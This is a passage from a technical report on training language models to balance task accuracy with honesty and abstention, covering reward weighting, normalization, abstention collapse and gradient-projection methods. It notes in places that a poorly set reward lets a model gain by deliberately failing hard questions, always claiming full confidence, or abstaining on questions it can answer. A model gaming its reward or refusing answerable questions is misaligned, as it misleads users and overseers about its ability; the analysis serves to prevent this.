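The window moves because training changes the mix of outputs. Suppose each output's probability can change independently. With w = 1.2, which starts well inside the limits, right answers rise only from 30% to about 33%. At that peak, wrong guesses have fallen to 11%, abstentions have reached 56%, and the upper limit has dropped to 1.2. Right answers then decline, and the model eventually abstains every time on a question it could have learned to answer. With w = 0.8, abstentions peak at about 45%, and then right answers replace them. As wrong guesses disappear, both limits approach 1, and after that one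 objective can gain only as much as the other loses.

The window also differs between questions. If only 5% of the outputs were right and 55% were wrong, its lower limit would be about 0.08, so even a small honesty reward would encourage abstention. The next section covers how to set rewards and penalties so that a model abstains on the right questions.

In a real run, the developer can calculate the limits from logged rewards, averaging the variances and the covariance over rollout groups. If the average covariance is negative, both objectives rise for

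−Cov(R, H)/Var(H) < w < Var(R)/(−Cov(R, H)).

If it is positive, any positive weight passes. A weight near the middle of the range leaves some room for noise, but the developer should recalculate the limits at every checkpoint.

The limit of 1 on the Brier penalty's weight still applies, because this calculation predicts only the next training step, while the limit concerns which policy earns the most reward at the end of training. For the overconfident model in the previous section, the covariance between the task reward and the Brier reward was positive, so any weight would have passed. But a weight of 2 would make deliberate failure the best policy on hard questions.

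### How normalization changes the weight

Standard GRPO adds the weighted rewards and then divides by the group's standard deviation σ, so the chosen weight can lose much of its effect. Liu and colleagues propose GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately within the group, multiplies the results by the weights and adds them. It then normalizes over the whole batch, which keeps the advantages at a similar scale however many rewards there are.

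A group of two answers with an honesty weight of 0.5 illustrates the difference. The table gives the first answer's advantage before GDPO's final step. The second answer's advantage is equal in size and opposite in sign.

| First answer | Second answer | GRPO | GRPO without division by σ | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns the task reward | Earns nothing | +1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Earns both rewards | Earns nothing | +1 | +0.75 | +1.5 |
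| Earns the task reward | Earns the honesty reward | +1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |

GRPO gives all three cases the same advantage. In the last row, which compares a right guess with an abstention, GRPO favours the guess when the honesty weight w is below 1 and the abstention when w is above 1, at full strength in both cases. Under GDPO, the advantage of the guess is 1 − w, so it changes gradually with the weight.

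Liu and colleagues compared the methods on tool use, mathematics and code. On AIME, GDPO scored up to 6.3 points higher than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 2.3 points higher with a 4-billion-parameter model, while keeping more answers within the length limit. When they only left out the division by σ in the tool-use runs, the model failed to learn the required format. The rewards were for correctness, format, length and freedom from bugs, so the experiments show that GDPO can balance several rewards but do not test honesty.

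When an easy reward dominates whatever its weight, one solution is to give it only when the output also earns the harder reward. This works for format or length but would defeat an honesty reward. An abstention never earns the task reward, so it would never earn the honesty reward either. If a confidence score counted only on right answers, the model would learn to state a confidence of 1 every time.

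Separate normalization still divides by σ, so it enlarges tiny differences. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAW* that this does harm once the model has almost mastered a reward. In one example, fluctuations of 0.05 in one reward become advantages of about 1.4, nearly as large as the real signal from the other reward, and change which answer ranks first. A Brier reward is exposed to this problem because stated confidences rarely match exactly. If eight right answers have stated confidences between 0.90 and 0.92, GDPO gives those small differences as much weight as the differences between right and wrong answers in a mixed group.

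Opposing advantages can still cancel when GDPO adds them. *GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore discards answers whose advantages for different rewards have opposite signs or largely cancel. In the abstention example above, the stricter version of this filter would discard every right guess and every abstention, and keep only the wrong guesses. Training would make wrong guesses rarer, which is useful, but the honesty weight would no longer influence the choice between answering and abstaining. The paper's experiments cover tool use and the balance between helpfulness and safety.

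### Letting an algorithm set the weights

Since the best weight changes during training, an algorithm could adjust it automatically. Lu and Jiang compared nine established ways of combining objectives. Five work on the rewards, from a fixed weighted sum to weights that change during the run, and four use the gradients of the separate objectives. The objectives were again accuracy, brevity and clarity, not honesty, so the results only show how well these algorithms keep easier objectives from dominating a hard one.

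On Qwen2.5-1.5B, none of the nine algorithms for combining the rewards solved the problem. Eight improved brevity and clarity while accuracy fell at least 10 points below its peak, and the ninth failed to learn. One gradient-based method lost 42 points of accuracy. On Qwen3-1.7B, under the same training procedure, only the fixed weighted sum had this problem. The choice of model may therefore matter more than the choice among these algorithms.

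Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, adjusts the weights using the covariance law:

1. For each objective, it calculates the covariance between the reward and the advantages that training actually uses.
2. It keeps a moving average of this covariance.
3. If the average is below a chosen target, it raises that objective's weight. It never lowers a weight directly, though each objective's share of the total can fall.

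Averaged over three runs on MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached a final accuracy of 0.435 with COVER, compared with 0.358 with equal fixed weights, but brevity fell from 0.959 to 0.859. Training on accuracy alone reached 0.535, so COVER recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost by combining the objectives.

This result depended on setting the target covariance for accuracy at 0.40, which the model never reached. The covariance normally lay between 0.05 and 0.16, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step, until it made up 74% of the total weight. With a target of 0.15, within the normal range, final accuracy was 0.351, no better than with fixed weights. The gain thus came from steadily shifting weight towards accuracy, and a developer could try doing the same with a simple schedule.

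COVER did little harm where the objectives already improved together. On grade-school mathematics, its accuracy was 0.830, compared with 0.848 for fixed weights. But it could not prevent a sudden collapse in a summarization task. On a 7-billion-parameter model, only one of the tested targets both reliably reduced the fall in accuracy and ended with higher accuracy than fixed weights.

SAW, a method from He and colleagues, weights each reward in proportion to its standard deviation divided by its mean, so a reward gets little weight if nearly every answer earns it. In tool-use tests with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, SAW raised overall accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points.

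This rule would be risky for abstention because it gives rare rewards more weight. If a model answers half its questions correctly and abstains on 2% of them, the ratio is 1 for the task reward and 7 for the abstention reward. Abstention would then receive seven times the weight of a right answer, whatever weighting the developer intended. *UCPO* (2026) is designed for abstention-like rewards. It normalizes definite and uncertain answers separately and adjusts the reward for uncertainty as the model and the difficulty of the questions change.

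When the honesty term is a Brier penalty, any automatic method for setting the weights should cap the honesty weight at the weight on correctness. Both COVER and SAW can raise it higher, and the model can then earn more reward on hard questions by failing deliberately. COVER could raise the honesty weight even when nothing is wrong, because the covariance also shrinks when an objective has stopped improving. In the grade-school mathematics run, COVER raised the accuracy weight on 77% of steps for that reason, and a well-calibrated model could trigger the same response for honesty.

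## Rewarding "I don't know" without teaching the model to abstain on everything

How much an abstention should earn depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A common way to express this is to give +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the penalty. If a model has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ.

Answering therefore beats abstaining when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input.

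If abstaining earns h instead of 0, the threshold becomes (λ + h)/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining therefore sets the same 75% threshold as a penalty of 3 with no reward for abstaining. Bottman and Oblomkov point out that the bluffing threshold described earlier is the same rule with the roles reversed.

The rule identifies the policy that earns the most reward, but training can fail to reach that policy if GRPO erases the penalty or the model learns to abstain on everything.

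### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose that evaluations tell the model the penalty, as some school examinations do. The prompt asks for an answer only if the model is more than t confident, and it says that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Putting that penalty into Chow's rule gives a threshold of exactly t. (The paper pairs t = 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

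When the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, no single model can be best for every user, because one that abstains often loses points if the penalty is lenient, and one that rarely abstains loses points if it is harsh. When the prompt states the penalty, one model can adapt to each user's penalty, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. An auditor can check for it by comparing the model's right and wrong answers at several confidence thresholds, without asking the model for a confidence number.

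Kalai, Nachum and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt such instructions, since nine of the ten they examined graded answers simply as right or wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of their paper published in *Nature*, calls tests with these instructions "open rubric" evaluations.

Stating a penalty for wrong answers rarely led models to abstain if they had not been trained with one. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested eleven leading models of the time on mathematics, medical and science questions with stated penalties of 1 to 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and answered more than 10% incorrectly. At a penalty of 100, such a model averages −9 points per question or worse, while a model that always abstains gets 0. Newer models may respond better, but the result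 suggests that training should include the penalty too.

### Training with a fixed penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues call their training method Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate model for each penalty, using the +1, 0, −λ reward. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition math problems. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, give points per 100 problems under two penalties.

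| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

The first step, to a penalty of 1, is well worth taking because it removed five wrong answers for each right answer lost. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lost about seven right answers for each wrong one removed, which is worthwhile only for someone who considers a wrong answer at least seven times as bad as a right one is good.

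A model may abstain on a question it could have answered. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which some people always lie and others always tell the truth. With a penalty of 1, the model solved 77.5% and abstained on 19.5%. When they asked again after each abstention, up to 64 attempts in total, it solved 92.5% and abstained on 0.5%. Most of the abstentions were therefore on puzzles the model could solve on another attempt.

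Higher penalties made training on the puzzles unstable. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell back to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a penalty of 1 with standard GRPO on factual questions from a benchmark called CRAG. These are the results for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct when it could read retrieved documents:

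| Reward in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right or wrong only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Penalty of 1, abstention earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Penalty of 1, abstention earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Penalty of 1, abstention earns 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Compared with training that scored answers only as right or wrong, training that gave 0 for abstaining lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20 points. Accuracy fell more without retrieved documents. Over four question sets, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 28.6% right without the abstention reward and 18.6% with it, though its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 12.9%.

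Wei and colleagues also tried labelling in advance the questions whose answers the model did not know. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, where none was right, gave +1 for abstaining. Adding these labels to the penalty of 1 raised the share of wrong answers on CRAG from 19.4% to 21.9%. They attribute the increase to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training.

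### How GRPO erases the penalty

Suppose a rollout group contains four wrong answers and four abstentions, and abstentions score 0. With a penalty of 9 for wrong answers, the mean reward is −4.5 and the standard deviation σ is 4.5, so standard GRPO gives each abstention an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. With a penalty of 1, the mean is −0.5 and σ is 0.5, so the advantages are the same despite the smaller penalty. In any group with only two different rewards, the advantages after division by σ depend only on how many responses received each reward.

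A group that contains all three outcomes keeps some of the information:

| Group of eight | Penalty | Advantages with division by σ | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 wrong, 4 abstained | 1 | wrong −1, abstained +1 | wrong −0.5, abstained +0.5 |
| 4 wrong, 4 abstained | 9 | wrong −1, abstained +1 | wrong −4.5, abstained +4.5 |
| 2 right, 2 wrong, 4 abstained | 1 | right +1.41, wrong −1.41, abstained 0 | right +1, wrong −1, abstained 0 |
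| 2 right, 2 wrong, 4 abstained | 9 | right +0.74, wrong −1.72, abstained +0.49 | right +3, wrong −7, abstained +2 |

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse what happens when the model rarely answers a question. Most groups of sampled responses then contain only abstentions, and the rest usually contain a single answer. In a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty for wrong answers. Training therefore favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

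With a penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%. On a question where that chance is 70%, the full penalty discourages answering while attempts are common, but once attempts are rare, the penalty is erased and training encourages answering. The two effects balance when about one response per group is an attempt, so the group size, rather than the developer's chosen penalty, determines how often the model answers such questions.

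TruthRL avoids this error because its penalty is 1. For any higher penalty, the developer should subtract the group mean without dividing by σ.

### When the model stops answering altogether

Removing the division does not prevent a separate failure that Che and colleagues analyse. Let a be the chance that a model attempts a question. Training adjusts the log-odds of attempting, v = ln(a/(1 − a)), and a small change in v changes a by a(1 − a) times as much. Let m = (1 + λ)p − λ be the average reward for an attempt, v₀ the starting value of v, and β the weight of the KL penalty. The combined push on v is then

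a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The KL penalty should pull v back to v₀, but the factor a(1 − a) weakens that pull as well as the effect of the reward. When the model attempts one question in a thousand, both are about a thousandth of their values in the brackets.

This would do little harm if each question had its own v. Questions worth answering have a positive m, so training would raise their v. But a language model shares parameters across questions, so an update that discourages guesses on hard questions can also discourage answers to easy ones.

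Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5, and the model has a 25% chance of answering correctly on 80% of the training questions and a 95% chance on the rest. An attempt earns an average of −3.1 on the hard questions and +0.7 on the easy ones, or −2.4 overall. If the model can't tell the two kinds apart well, training makes it less willing to answer anything. By the time it has stopped guessing on hard questions, it rarely attempts the easy ones either, so it gets almost no signal that answering them would earn reward. The average reward still rises from −2.4 towards 0, so training appears to be working.

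In the simplified model that Che and colleagues analyse, collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that average accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ).
- The decisions to answer different questions depend on a shared signal with a limited range.
- Abstention is an action that the model can choose during training.

They calculate that the KL weight must be about 0.04 to 0.14, depending on how often the starting model answers, to make total abstention a worse policy than the starting one. They say the weights used in practice are typically 0.001 to 0.05. An entropy bonus, which rewards variety, fades in the same way as the KL penalty. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty would help in theory, because the penalty would then grow without limit as the probability of the starting model's answers approaches zero.

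### The collapse in two language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions and a threshold of 82%. They built the training set to meet the first condition: the model had a 15–35% chance of answering correctly on four fifths of the questions and at least a 90% chance on the rest. The first token of each output had to be one of two symbols, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so the researchers could directly read the model's probability of choosing to answer. They did not divide by σ.

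On 500 new questions whose answers the model knew well, its median chance of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, and was at most 0.002% by step 8,000. All three seeds gave this result. When forced to answer, the model was right 94–97% of the time, so it still had the knowledge.

A control run removed only the hard questions' contribution to the reward gradient. The median chance of answering the well-known questions stayed at 100% in all three seeds, so the harm came from updates on the hard questions. At the end of the collapsed runs, the measured task gradient was exactly zero and the gradient of the KL penalty was almost zero.

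Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed, in a single run, although it began by abstaining on about half the questions it could answer. Its median chance of answering stayed near 0.01% for roughly 6,000 steps. It recovered somewhere between steps 6,300 and 7,900, and the median ended at 100%, but the average was only 65%. Collapse can be temporary, but few developers would keep training a model that had abstained on nearly everything for 6,000 steps.

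These experiments show that the collapse is real, but the training set was designed to cause it, and ordinary written abstentions may behave differently from a forced choice between two symbols. The earlier puzzle results fit the theory fairly well. Without a penalty, Mohamadi and colleagues' model reached 84% accuracy, just above the 83% threshold for a penalty of 5. That was below the thresholds for 10 and 20 (91% and 95%), the two penalties that caused a spike and a collapse. Another possible cause is that overlong or badly formatted outputs received half the penalty, which also made a short "I don't know" the safer choice.

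TruthRL is harder to explain. Che and colleagues suggest that retrieved documents may have made answering worthwhile on average. But without retrieval, the Qwen model trained with a simple right-or-wrong reward answered nearly every CRAG question and got 35% right, well below the 50% threshold. The TruthRL version still answered about a third of the questions and got 74% of those right. If the training questions were similarly hard, losing reward on average by answering everything is not enough by itself to make a model abstain on everything.

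### Moving abstention out of training

The repair that Che and colleagues propose removes the third condition. During training, the model must answer every question and report a confidence c. With Y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)².

After training, a rule replaces the answer with "I don't know" whenever c is below the threshold. A developer can change the threshold without retraining. Since the model can't abstain during training, every answer gives a signal about both accuracy and confidence.

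This is the Brier reward from the previous section with more weight on correctness. The limit given there allows equal weights (α = 1), but Che and colleagues require α > 1, because at α = 1 a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence has no first-order incentive to improve.

With α = 2 on the same mixture of questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved, unlike the collapsed runs. Its coverage of the questions it knew well rose from 47% to 78–81% with the rule applied at the 82% threshold, and its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended at 98% coverage and a Brier score of 0.05.

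The confidence came from a small linear layer that read the model's internal state. It was not a number that the model wrote, so the results do not show that the repair works for written confidence. (The section on separate outputs for confidence covers how to train them.)

### Training one model for many thresholds

Users can choose their own threshold if a rule is applied after training, or if the model is trained to follow a threshold stated in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose. Mohamadi and colleagues tried the second approach by choosing a penalty at random for each mathematics problem and stating it in the prompt. The abstention rate differed by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points when they trained a separate model for each penalty.

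An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT), also trained on random targets, but the resulting model ignored them. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* attributes this to the division by σ. In its reproduction of ERT, rollout groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer, so almost no group carried information about the size of the penalty. Doubling the group size to 16 did not help.

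Their own method, RLEC, makes three changes to ERT:

1. It subtracts the group mean but does not divide by σ.
2. It multiplies all rewards by (1 − t)^b, where t is the target. At a target of 0.9, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs 9 when b = 0, but they earn 0.1 and cost 0.9 when b = 1. The threshold stays at 90%, while high targets no longer dominate the updates.
3. It raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so that the model gets a strong signal early on and smaller, more stable updates later.

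The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 math and HotpotQA questions with targets from 0 to 0.9. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%. Changing the target had little effect on ERT or TruthRL. When the model had to answer every question, its pooled accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 58.2% after training on correctness alone.

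The model's accuracy follows the target but doesn't always reach it. When the target was 90%, accuracy was 81%. The gap was largest on questions about obscure facts, such as those in SimpleQA-Verified, where accuracy fell short of the target by 38 points on average.

The evidence for removing the division is stronger than the evidence for the schedule. When the researchers restored the division, the abstention curves for different targets overlapped again. With b fixed at 1, the model also failed to separate the targets. With b fixed at 0, it learned to separate them, but its abstention rate swung sharply during training. Its final score for balancing right and wrong answers was slightly better than with the schedule (0.222 against 0.214), though its accuracy when forced to answer was half a point lower. The researchers ran each setting only once.

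RLCR, the calibration reward from the previous section, is a strong alternative when a simple rule turns the model's stated confidence into abstentions. On the same measure, RLCR scored higher than RLEC with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214) but lower with a 30-billion-parameter one (0.236 against 0.261). RLEC also offers finer control, because the RLCR model stated confidence only in steps of 0.1.

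RLEC shows that a model can learn selective abstention as an action, even with targets as high as 0.9. It fixes the erased penalty but may not prevent the collapse, since Che and colleagues' models collapsed without any division by σ. RLEC also used no KL penalty, so it doesn't test whether one can keep a model from collapsing.

The random targets may have protected it. With RLEC's mixture of targets, answering everything is worthwhile on average if accuracy is above about 58% when b = 0, or about 41% when b = 1. (These thresholds were calculated for this report, not taken from the RLEC paper.) With a single target of 0.9, answering everything would require 90% accuracy to be worthwhile. It is therefore unknown whether RLEC's changes would prevent collapse on Che and colleagues' training set.

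### Warning signs to log

Before training, the developer can check the starting model's accuracy when it answers everything. If that accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ), the model may learn to abstain on everything. The developer can then lower the penalty, add easier questions or use a confidence report instead. Another option is to start with a low penalty and raise it later, which a later section covers with the two-stage methods.

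During training, average reward is a poor warning sign of collapse because it rises as the model collapses. Coverage is a much better one if it is logged separately for easy and hard questions, since a fall on hard questions alone may be what the developer wanted. The collapse took fewer than ten steps in Che and colleagues' runs, so the developer should check coverage at every step early on.

The log should also record how many rollout groups contain one, two or three different rewards. Groups with a single reward produce no update, but the log should count all-correct, all-wrong and all-abstained groups separately, because all-correct groups are harmless. If the model attempts a question 10% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight contain only abstentions. If it attempts the question 1% of the time, 92% do. If groups with all three outcomes are rare, dividing by σ will erase most of the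 penalty.

These counts help show whether a run can still recover. When abstention on easy puzzles reached 97% in Mohamadi and colleagues' run, about 22% of groups of eight would still have contained at least one attempt. At the end of Che and colleagues' smaller runs, fewer than one group in 6,000 would have contained one.

The most direct test uses questions that the model solved reliably before training. The developer sets aside a few hundred of them, tracks how often the model abstains, and forces it to answer at some checkpoints. If the model abstains more often but its forced answers remain accurate, it is declining questions it can still answer. If the forced answers also become less accurate, training has damaged the model's ability to solve the questions, and changing the abstention reward alone may not restore it.

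## Projecting one gradient away from the other

Gradient projection is meant for objectives that interfere through the model's shared parameters. It calculates a separate gradient for each objective and removes the part of one that would harm the other, without changing the rewards. Most tests on language models come from safety training, where learning to refuse dangerous requests may make a model worse at mathematics or code.

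### Three ways to combine two gradients

The basic rules come from multi-task learning, which trains one network for several jobs. Here t is the task gradient and h is the honesty gradient, each pointing in the direction that improves its own objective.

Désidéri's multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), published in 2012, steps along the shortest vector of the form αt + (1 − α)h, with α between 0 and 1. Unless that vector is t or h, a small step along it improves both objectives by the same amount.

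*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced PCGrad, which acts only when t · h is negative. It then replaces the two gradients with

t′ = t − (t · h / |h|²) h and h′ = h − (t · h / |t|²) t

and steps along t′ + h′. Otherwise it uses the plain sum. The rule works for policy gradients without any other change.

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), from 2021, starts with the average gradient g₀ = (t + h)/2. It searches nearby for the update d that does the most for whichever objective gains less:

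maximise the smaller of t · d and h · d, subject to |d − g₀| ≤ c|g₀|.

With c = 0 this is the plain average, and a larger c allows a larger correction.

Suppose the task gradient is t = (1, 0) and the honesty gradient is h = (−1, 1), so their inner product is −1. The plain sum is (0, 1), which improves honesty but makes no progress on the task. PCGrad changes t to (0.5, 0.5) and h to (0, 1), and their sum, (0.5, 1.5), improves both.

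| Method | Update | Task gain | Honesty gain | Task / honesty gain for a step of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 / 1.00 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 / 0.45 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.32 / 0.63 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.4 | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.37 / 0.56 |

When step lengths are equal, PCGrad loses about a third of the honesty gain. It seems to make task progress without this loss only because its step is longer.

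Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, show that PCGrad is a weighted sum of the gradients whose weights change at every step. For two conflicting gradients with cosine similarity cos, the weight on t is 1 + |cos| × |h|/|t|, and the weight on h is the same with the lengths swapped. In the example these weights are 2 and 1.5, so a weighted sum in the ratio 4:3 would move in the same direction. So PCGrad shifts weight towards the shorter gradient. When the gradients have equal length, it only makes the step longer.

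A developer who cares more about the task can leave t unchanged and project only h. The update is then (1, 1), which produces the full gain of 1 on the task and no gain on honesty.

### Keeping a layer's responses fixed

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply projection to safety training with GRPO. Their method, NSPO, doesn't compare two gradients at each step. It finds out before training which directions general tasks use inside each layer, and keeps safety updates out of them:

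1. The researchers ran 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and code data through the starting model. They recorded the vectors that entered each linear layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. These vectors form the columns of a matrix K.
2. They used the eigenvalues of KKᵀ to measure how strongly the recorded vectors use each direction, and kept only directions with an eigenvalue of at most 0.0005.
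3. They trained the model with a safety classifier as the reward and no KL penalty, and projected the gradient for each W onto the directions they had kept.

An update Δ built this way satisfies ΔK = 0, so (W + Δ)K = WK, and the layer's outputs for the recorded vectors stay the same. For example, if a layer has two inputs and one output, and general tasks only produce inputs of the form (x, 0), then projecting a safety gradient of (3, 2) leaves (0, 2). An update along (0, 2) can change the output for (x, 1) without changing the output for (x, 0).

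The guarantee covers only the recorded vectors. If it holds in every trained layer and training changes nothing else, the model's predictions on the sampled text stay the same. But a new problem may use directions that the 1,000 examples did not. Even the recorded responses can drift a little, because the eigenvalues below the cutoff are small but not zero. Niu and colleagues write that such an update does not degrade general capabilities, but that claim needs experimental testing.

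Their experiments support it. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after training with NSPO or one of two earlier methods, BFPO and W-DOOR. The first two columns give the share of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K (mathematics) | MATH | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 13.8% | 41.9% | 81.7% | 74.8% | 24.1% |
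| BFPO | 11.3% | 34.3% | 83.9% | 74.6% | 24.4% |
| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 15.0% | 57.9% | 37.2% | 22.2% |
| NSPO | 0.5% | 19.5% | 82.0% | 75.1% | 24.1% |

NSPO scored nearly as well as W-DOOR on safety, and its mathematics scores did not collapse as W-DOOR's did. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, it lowered the share of HarmBench attacks that succeeded from 7.5% to 0.2%. Its largest loss on that model was on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, where the win rate fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. All seven safety tests consist of harmful requests, so they would not show whether a model also refuses harmless ones.

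These baselines differ from NSPO in more than projection, so comparing NSPO with GRPO trained on the same reward is more informative. GRPO without a KL penalty made the models safe but damaged their general abilities. Adding the penalty protected those abilities but lost much of the safety gain. NSPO kept most of the safety gain and most of the general abilities. It took 102 seconds per training step on the Qwen model, compared with 94 for GRPO without the penalty and 129 with it.

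With NSPO, the developer still has to choose a balance between safety and general abilities. When Niu and colleagues raised the number of recorded examples from 500 to 2,000, the model kept more of its general abilities but safety got worse, because fewer directions remained free. Changing the eigenvalue cutoff has a similar effect.

### Keeping a few losses fixed

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, protect much less than a whole layer's responses. Their method, OGPSA, protects the loss on a few small reference datasets:

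1. Every few training steps, it calculates the loss gradient on about 200 examples from each reference set. The main experiments use one set for helpfulness (UltraFeedback) and one for truthfulness (HaluEval).
2. It converts these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors u₁ and u₂.
3. It subtracts the safety gradient's components along them, g̃ = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂, and steps along the result.

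To first order, the step leaves both reference losses unchanged, and no other direction that does so improves safety faster. Sun and colleagues state that this holds only locally and for the chosen losses, with no guarantee for benchmark scores. Unlike PCGrad, OGPSA subtracts the shared component even when the objectives agree, so it also removes parts of safety updates that would have helped the reference abilities.

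The experiments used supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They did not use policy gradients. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when the two methods followed one another:

| Training | StrongReject (safety) | WildChat (safety) | SimpleQA (facts) | IFEval (instructions) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
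| None | 44.8 | 16.0 | 3.3 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| Standard safety training | 95.5 | 65.8 | 0.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| With general data mixed in | 73.2 | 35.2 | 3.5 | 56.9 | 70.9 |
| With OGPSA | 97.1 | 63.6 | 3.0 | 64.0 | 70.6 |

OGPSA kept nearly all the safety gain and restored instruction following, though MMLU ended slightly lower than with standard training. Sun and colleagues also report that OGPSA raises the average relative gain across ten benchmarks from 34% to 43%, but this figure is harder to interpret because SimpleQA alone accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 added points. The SimpleQA score differs by only 2.5 percentage points, which is a large relative change because the starting score is so low.

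SimpleQA is also the closest thing to a measure of honesty in these results, but it is only a rough one, because the score in the main results does not separate wrong answers from declined ones. A fall from 3.3 to 0.5 could mean that the model invents more answers or that it now declines nearly everything, which would be opposite changes in honesty.

With DPO alone, the SimpleQA score fell to 1.57. Protecting only the helpfulness gradient brought it back to 1.94, and protecting only the truthfulness gradient to 3.17, so the reference data has to match the ability at risk. When the researchers calculated the reference gradients only once, the score ended at 1.50, no better than without protection. Calculating the extra gradients lengthened a fine-tuning run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with over four hours for mixing in general data.

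### Clipped CAGrad in preference training

CAGrad can undermine a developer's choice to give one objective more weight than another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, found that CAGrad's correction often put most of its weight on the objective the developer cared about less. Their version starts from the gradient combined using the developer's weights, and caps each weight in the correction at the developer's weight for that objective. If the developer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction's are 0.3 and 0.7, the cap lowers the 0.7 to 0.2. After rescaling, the preferred objective gets 60% of the correction's weight instead of 30%.

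The experiments used DPO to train models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on three pairs of objectives: quality versus brevity in summaries, quality versus faithfulness in summaries, and helpfulness versus harmlessness. In the first pair, the objectives conflicted outright in 60% of the training examples because annotators preferred the longer summary. Across five settings of the weights, clipped CAGrad reached better combinations of quality and brevity than a weighted sum of the same losses. The safety results were less consistent. With equal weights, clipped CAGrad won 47 to 71% of comparisons with two baselines, as scored by a judge model that prioritized harmlessness, and its win rate was below 50% in three of eight cases.

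Faithfulness is related to honesty, since an unfaithful summary adds claims that the source does not support. But faithfulness does not show whether the model knows how likely it is to be right.

Chen and colleagues also prove that wherever clipped CAGrad converges, the gradient of the user's weighted sum is zero. Ordinary training on the weighted sum is also meant to reach such a point. Any advantage of clipped CAGrad must therefore come from the path it takes during training, from which of several such points it reaches, or from stopping before it converges.

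### Projection with policy gradients

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, provide the most relevant test for GRPO-style training. They trained Qwen3-4B on two pairs of rewards: helpfulness with harmlessness, and correct mathematics with short answers. Their method calculates a separate clipped policy gradient for each reward and combines the two in one of two ways:

- If the gradients conflict, it uses PCGrad for helpfulness and harmlessness. For mathematics, it protects the correctness gradient and projects only the length gradient.
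- If they agree, it turns the sum partway towards a more balanced mix. When one gradient is four times as long as the other, for example, the balanced mix counts it only twice as much. The turn is larger when the gradients are more similar.

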